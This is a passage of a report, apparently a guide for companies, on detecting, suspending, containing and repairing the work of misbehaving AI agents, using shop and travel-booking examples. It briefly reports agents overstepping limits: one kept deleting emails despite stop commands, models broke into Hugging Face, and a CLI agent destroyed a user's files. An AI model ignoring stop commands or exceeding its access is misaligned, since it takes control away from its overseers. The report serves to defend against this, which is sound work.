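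A company can presume that its agent is working correctly, just as a court can presume that a computer is. For example, when a supplier reports that a payment has not arrived, an employee might see "paid" in the agent's log and tell the supplier to check again. The Bentham's Gaze article *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* points out that the legal presumption also affects payment disputes, so a customer who takes such a dispute to court may face the same presumption again.

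### What people find that checks miss

Despite these problems, people do catch failures that automated checks let through. People reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's study, and programmers objected to decisions that the models in Sun and colleagues' test often missed. Woods also lists the flight crew's "central role" in resolving automation misbehaviour as one of the study's main themes. These examples leave out every error that nobody noticed.

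The people who noticed usually had their own knowledge of what should have happened. The programmers knew what they had asked for, and subpostmasters knew how they had run their branches. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had no stake in the code, and the dangerous command appeared among many routine requests. The studies differ too much to prove that this explains the results, but it is a reasonable basis for deciding where to put people.

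### Making notice more likely

The shop can start by asking for fewer approvals. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each of 180 refunds works for half an hour. The clerk could instead use that time to spend three minutes on each of the ten refunds that would be most costly or hardest to reverse. Automated checks would have to cover the other 170. Anthropic similarly still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

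It also helps if the agent asks for approval when the clerk is likely to have an opinion. If a courier strike delays hundreds of parcels, the clerk could approve the agent's plan for compensating customers instead of clicking through every payment. A mistake in the plan would affect every payment, so the plan needs a spending limit.

When a refund needs approval, the screen should show the clerk evidence that did not come from the agent. For the two lamps, this would be the customer's email and the order's price list, shown next to the proposed amount. The mismatch is hard to miss when "Desk lamp, £40" appears beside "refund £140", whereas the agent's summary might read only "refund for returned lamp". A longer explanation from the agent is a poor substitute. Woods cites a study in which an AI's explanations did not improve how well people and the AI performed together. The shop could also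 have the clerk select the returned item before the agent's figure appears, but this may not prevent every error. Some of the pathology experts changed right answers to wrong ones even though they had given their own estimates first.

The shop can test whether approval works by planting a few wrong refunds in the clerk's queue, as it does for the monitor. If the clerk approves most of them, the shop should shorten the queue or improve the screen before blaming the clerk.

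Customers and suppliers need a complaints channel that the agent does not run, staffed by people who check complaints against the bank's or warehouse's records as well as the agent's log. The staff should also count complaints across all customers, because eight reports of missing refunds in a day suggest a fault, even if each one alone looks like a customer's mistake. The channel should be open to people who have never dealt with the company, and it should not require a customer number. The Philadelphia police had no reason to expect a tip from an AI model, and a stranger who receives a supplier's money may not be a customer.

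The people who run the channel need the power to suspend the agent without first proving what is wrong with it. Suppose 1% of the shop's 180 daily customers complain about a refund that was correct. Suspending the agent after two complaints in a day would cause a false suspension on more than half of all days, while a threshold of six would cause one about one day in 100. If a fault then spoiled 10% of refunds and half of those customers complained, the shop would expect about 11 complaints a day, including the mistaken ones, which is well above the threshold of six.

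A single specific, serious complaint should be enough to pause an agent. For example, if a supplier can show that its money went to another company's account, the payments agent should stop sending money while someone checks the bank details.

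## Stopping the agent, repairing its work and rehearsing both

Someone on duty can act on a complaint only if they have the authority and the means to stop the agent. Suppose a travel company's agent books, changes and cancels hotel rooms, charges customers' cards and emails confirmations. It takes 200 actions an hour, day and night. A hotel chain renumbers its properties, and an update leaves some of the old numbers in the travel company's hotel list. About 2% of the agent's actions now involve the wrong hotel. The hotels accept the bookings, the charges go through and every health check passes.

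### Who may suspend the agent

The travel company has to decide in advance how much evidence it needs to suspend the agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that favours stopping. When OpenAI's monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the teams on call must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The travel company might want a shorter limit, because its agent would take another 100 actions in that half hour.

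Stopping has its own cost. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at a US bank regulator, points out that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is itself an operational incident. He recommends graduated controls, from slowing the agent down to a full stop. The travel company could match such steps to the evidence:

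| Evidence | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm or one credible complaint | The agent drafts bookings but a clerk sends them | Anyone on duty |
| A hotel's own record contradicts the agent's | The agent makes no changes at all | The duty manager |
| The agent is working around a limit, or nobody can tell what it is doing | Staff revoke all its access and isolate it | The duty manager or the security engineer, whoever is reached first |

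The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Such a rule could apply the first response at any hour without staff having to act.

### What to cut off first

AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a runbook for people without AI expertise, gives an order for containing an agent. It advises taking the first step that stops the harm:

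1. Revoke the agent's credentials at the services it uses.
2. Disconnect it from the network.
3. Freeze its process, which keeps its working memory intact.
4. Kill the process.

Killing the process comes last because it destroys the agent's working memory, which may be the only record of why it acted. The agent may not obey a typed stop command. In one incident that the runbook draws on, an agent working on an email inbox kept deleting emails despite repeated stop commands until its operator killed the process at the machine. The runbook is based on public accounts of incidents, and its publisher says nobody has yet tested it in a real one.

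For the travel company, the first step means revoking the agent's access at the hotels' reservation system, the payment provider and the mail service. Staff must deal with queued work separately, because if 300 confirmations are waiting in the mail service, they will go out even after the agent loses access. Staff must also look for anything else the agent started, such as scheduled tasks, sub-agents, cloud jobs and new accounts. They can do this quickly only if the company already has a list of everything the agent can reach.

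Operators should not ask the agent to tidy up its open bookings before it stops. It would be relying on the same wrong information that led to the original error, as the Cruise car did when it tried to pull over.

Some commercial products offer stops of different sizes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the agent's credentials. Smaller stops are less disruptive, but the right size depends on the cause of the problem. Every session of the booking agent reads the same hotel list, so halting only the session behind a complaint would leave the others making the same mistake.

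### Work left half done

A sudden stop can interrupt the agent after it sends a charge but before the payment provider replies. Charging the card again might take the money twice, and assuming the charge succeeded might leave the hotel unpaid.

The usual protection is idempotency, in which each request carries a unique identifier and the receiving service ignores a second request with the same one. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested how well this works by crashing an agent's software at chosen points and checking a separate record of what had happened in the target system. In 200 trials involving crashes or repeated requests, simpler designs repeated the action 117 times and the full design never did.

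Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks the target system to find out what happened. There were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action. For the travel company, unique identifiers alone would prevent a double charge, but staff would not know whether the customer had paid. The full design handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, though that is probably fast enough for an agent taking 200 actions an hour. Xu's target was a small test database, so a real payment service may behave differently.

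Restarting the agent to finish its interrupted work is risky. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) explains that an agent restored to an earlier point composes a slightly different request the second time. A hotel could then mistake the repeated request for a new booking. Conventional software can more safely complete or cancel the original requests using the log.

### Compensation and its limits

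The company can't erase an action that has taken effect, but it can often correct it with a second action. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, called this a compensating transaction and gave the example of paying an underpaid employee the difference. Bookkeepers likewise add a correcting entry instead of altering the old one. Gray also identified "real" actions that nobody can undo, such as a cash machine dispensing money.

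*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) extended the idea to long tasks by splitting each task into a series of short transactions, each with its own compensation. If the transactions don't all finish, the system runs the compensations for those that did.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call an agent makes, so that it can undo completed steps when a later one fails. Suppose the agent books a flight and then a hotel, but can't get a car. The software first retries and looks for an alternative. If both fail, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, using the confirmation numbers in the log. It works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

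The method has two weaknesses when an agent acts wrongly. First, it starts only when an error is reported, and the wrong hotel bookings trigger no error unless somebody has written a check for them. Second, if the software can't find a compensating tool, it assumes that the original action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and the assumption would be wrong for a tool that sends messages.

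Even a successful compensation may leave some harm behind.

| Wrong action | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Charged a customer too much | Refund the difference | Overdraft fees while the customer waited |
| Booked the wrong hotel | Cancel it and book the right one | A cancellation fee, or no room left at the right hotel |
| Cancelled a valid booking | Book again | A higher price |
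| Emailed the wrong address for a hotel | Send a correction | A train ticket to the wrong town |
| Sent one customer's itinerary to another | Ask the recipient to delete it and tell the affected customer | The recipient has already read it |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last kind. The company can also move some actions into an easier class by delaying them. For example, an email held for an hour before it is sent is easy to cancel in that time.

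The agent is a poor choice to repair its own work, because if it has misunderstood the state of the world, it will base its repairs on the same misunderstanding. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recounts how Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder, missed the error and lost a user's files by moving them one by one to the folder that did not exist. When the user asked it to reverse the moves, it looked for the files in that same nonexistent folder.

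### Finding the last trusted point

To find the wrong actions, staff need to check the agent's work back to the last trusted point, which is the latest time at which an independent check showed that the work was right. That point may be much earlier than the first complaint.

Suppose a guest complains on 14 June, and staff discover that someone updated the hotel list on 5 June. The last trusted point is still 31 May, when the company last compared its bookings with the hotels' own records, because another change could have caused errors before 5 June. Staff can move that point forward by checking samples from the days in between, but small samples are unreliable. If 2% of bookings are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5% of the time for a sample of 150.

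Staff have to correct individual records rather than restore the whole database from a backup, as the company might after an outage. Restoring the 31 May copy would also erase the records of the 98% of later actions that were right, while the hotels would still hold those bookings.

Good records make repair much faster. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking each external action to the records that justified it, so that one bad record leads to a limited list of actions to repair. If every booking recorded which version of the hotel list the agent used, a single search would find every booking that might need repair. However, only 27 of the 435 works in the survey included any way to roll back. Tracing every consequence is impractical. Gray reported in 1981 that records of which transactions depend on which others grow exponentially. The travel company could reasonably trace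 each booking to its charge and confirmation and stop there.

While the agent is suspended, clerks may repeat its mistakes if they use the same hotel list. They should use the chain's own current list and treat every booking made since the last trusted point as unverified. They also can't do all of the agent's work. If each action takes a clerk six minutes, 200 actions an hour would need 20 clerks, and the repairs need clerks too. The fallback plan should therefore rank the work, for example by putting guests who arrive today or tomorrow first.

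### What a four-hour recovery target hides

The following calculation is this report's own. The agent takes 200 actions an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, or four an hour. Each wrong action takes a clerk 15 minutes to repair. The 13 hours and 60 days below are the ends of the range Wu reported for silent failures.

| Time until someone notices | Wrong actions | Repair work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16 | 4 hours |
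| 13 hours | 52 | 13 hours |
| 11 days | 1,056 | 264 hours |
| 60 days | 5,760 | 1,440 hours |

Suppose the company has a recovery time objective of four hours, counted from detection. Staff suspend the agent, correct the hotel list and restart it three hours later, which meets the target in every row. But to finish the repairs within four hours as well, the company would need four clerks after 13 hours of errors and 360 after 60 days.

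The long delays are probably worse than the table shows, because staff can't rebook a guest who has already spent the night in the wrong town. Such a guest would complain well before 60 days, but many kinds of error have nobody to report them. Wu estimates that silent failures took 10 to 100 times longer to detect than to repair, so a target measured from detection leaves out most of the incident.

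A better measure is a limit on wrong actions outstanding, meaning those that have taken effect and that nobody has corrected. The number peaks when the agent stops, at the hourly rate of wrong actions multiplied by the hours until then. The longest acceptable detection latency is therefore:

limit / wrong actions per hour − time needed to stop the agent

If the agent takes 4 wrong actions an hour, and the company can tolerate 40 outstanding and needs half an hour to stop the agent, it has 40 / 4 − 0.5 = 9.5 hours to detect the fault. A daily comparison with the hotels' records would be too slow, since 96 wrong actions could build up between checks.

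A fault that affects every action would reach the limit in 12 minutes, before anyone could stop the agent, even if they detected the fault immediately. The company could slow the agent down, stop it faster, or hold each action for an hour before it takes effect. The hold would give the company 42 minutes to detect the fault, provided that stopping the agent also stops the held actions. With the hold, customers who need a room the same night would have to go to a clerk.

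The company can't count wrong actions that nobody has found, but it can use the number of actions taken since the last clean independent check as a substitute. At an assumed error rate of 2%, a limit of 40 wrong actions allows 2,000 unchecked actions. The assumed rate is a judgement, so the company should record it where a reviewer can challenge it. It may also want separate limits for different types of action, because a wrongly cancelled room usually does more harm than a badly worded email.

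### What to show before the agent returns

Troy Leach of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is blunt about restarting too soon. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, writes that a system "brought back online before its behavior is validated is not recovered". The article had contributions from Rubrik, which sells recovery software, but the point is sound. Before the booking agent goes back to work, its owner should be able to show that:

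- staff have removed the cause, or added a check that blocks the error if they can't find the cause;
- the agent handles the bookings it got wrong, and a random 150 others, correctly in a test environment, judged against the hotels' records;
- the agent's own stored notes contain no old hotel numbers;
- the agent can't touch any booking that still needs repair;
- the check that should have caught the fault now does so.

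If a sample of 150 contains no errors, a 2% error rate is unlikely, but the sample could easily have missed rarer faults, so the agent should return in stages. It could start by writing drafts for clerks to send, then handle a tenth of the bookings. OpenAI did something similar after its models broke into Hugging Face, reviewing each suspended research workload separately. Many were still paused in August because they did not yet meet new security requirements.

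The owner also needs to know how the agent was set up when it last worked properly. Varela's article in Risk and Resilience Hub recommends recording the model version, the instructions and how fresh the data must be. If the model's supplier has since withdrawn that version, the company can't restore it and has to test the replacement as a new agent.

### An exercise in which the agent runs and is wrong

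This drill uses a copy of the booking system with test cards and simulated hotels. Many drills begin by switching something off, but in this one the agent runs at full speed and every health check passes. Staff know that an exercise will take place this month, but not when or what it will involve.

The controller, who runs the exercise, changes some numbers in the hotel list so that about 2% of the agent's actions concern the wrong hotel, and keeps a private record of those actions. The false data matter because agents handle them worse than obvious faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups by altering the responses of their tools. They passed an average of 8.6 to 10 runs out of 10 when a tool malfunctioned, but 4.2 to 5.2 with poor-quality data. Some of the models were older, such as GPT-4.1 mini, so the size of the gap may have changed.

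The passing marks below follow from the limit of 40 wrong actions.

| What the controller measures | What counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Time from the first wrong action until someone able to act knows of it | 9.5 hours or less |
| Time from then until the last action takes effect, including queued emails | 30 minutes or less |
| Wrong actions that staff find without the controller's record | All of them |
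| Correct bookings that staff change by mistake | None |
| Source the clerks use for manual bookings | The hotels' own list |
| Response to a false repair | Staff test it and refuse to restart the agent |

For the false repair, the controller offers a "corrected" list that still contains some old numbers. Knight Capital's engineers made their losses worse with a plausible fix, so staff should practise testing such fixes under pressure, with no credit for a quick restart.

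If nobody notices the fault within 9.5 hours, the team has failed the detection part of the drill. The controller should then tell staff about the fault and continue, because the company still needs to know how long the stop and the repairs take. Dave Chatterjee similarly recommends in INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026) that drills measure how long it takes to stop an agent, not just whether it can be stopped.

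### Breaking the system to test its alarms

The exercise tests people and alarms together, so it may not reveal that one alarm doesn't work. Sabotage testing checks each alarm separately. An engineer creates the fault that the alarm should catch, confirms that the alarm goes off, and then restores the system. Wu required this for every new check, and it exposed the 67 checks that had been running an empty instruction. It also caught checks that could never fail because they were finding their own text in the code they searched.

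Wu also ran 16 sabotage scenarios against the whole system, ten that repeated known incidents and six that tested suspected weaknesses. The system caught all 16, but only after the first attempts had exposed gaps and prompted new checks. The number caught on the first attempt would have been a better measure of the system's readiness, and a reviewer should ask for it.

For the travel company's wrong-hotel alarm, the test could go as follows:

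1. In the test system, move one booking to the wrong hotel and confirm that the duty manager's phone rings. An entry in a log is not enough.
2. Run a day of correct bookings and confirm that the alarm stays silent.
3. Switch off the program that raises the alarm and confirm that something else reports its absence.
4. Switch off the agent's own messaging service and confirm that the alarm still arrives.

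The last step follows Wu's rule that an alarm must not depend on the part that has failed. Wu also has a rule that an audit should only observe. One of the system's audits also corrected the job schedule, and a bug in the audit created duplicate entries three times before Wu stopped it from making changes.

Like trials of the agent itself, these tests need repeating after every change to the agent, its tools or its data.

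### Published runbooks and evidence of practice

AWS's *Implement break-glass operational runbooks* covers agents that "fail completely or behave unexpectedly". AWS advises companies to write step-by-step manual procedures, list backup contacts and set criteria for returning to automation. They should keep the runbook where they can read it when the agent's systems are down. Staff should talk through the procedures every quarter and carry them out twice a year.

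These are good practices, but the example triggers suit an outage better than the wrong bookings. One is an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, and the other is five minutes without the agent's infrastructure. The booking agent gets 2% of its actions wrong and reports none of them as errors, so it would set off neither. AWS's *Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* includes compensating transactions, but its suggested cut-offs likewise respond to errors and timeouts. A company that adopts these pages should add a trigger based on independent records, such as a hotel's own system contradicting two bookings in a day.

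The two runbooks complement each other. The AI Investigations runbook starts after an agent has done harm, so it is better suited to handling wrong actions. But it covers only the first four hours and gives little help with repairing the damage or returning the agent to service.

Evidence on whether companies have tried to stop their agents comes mostly from surveys. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared. American Banker's headline figure of 72% combines this group with the 38% who named regulatory reporting. A bank may still have some measures in place in the area where it is least prepared. According to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*, 56% of more than 3,400 professionals surveyed by the association ISACA did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident.

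Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of more than 300 IT decision-makers were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, while 32% tested those plans monthly. Keepit, which sells backup services, conducted the survey. AWS asks for less frequent testing than that, so the other 68% may include companies that test on a reasonable schedule.

None of these surveys timed a stop. Several security chiefs told Leach that testing a kill switch had revealed AI services that could not stop immediately and needed a series of isolation steps. This evidence is direct but anecdotal, though any company can find out whether it has the same problem. A reviewer should ask for the record of the last time someone stopped the agent, including when the order went out and when the agent's last action took effect.
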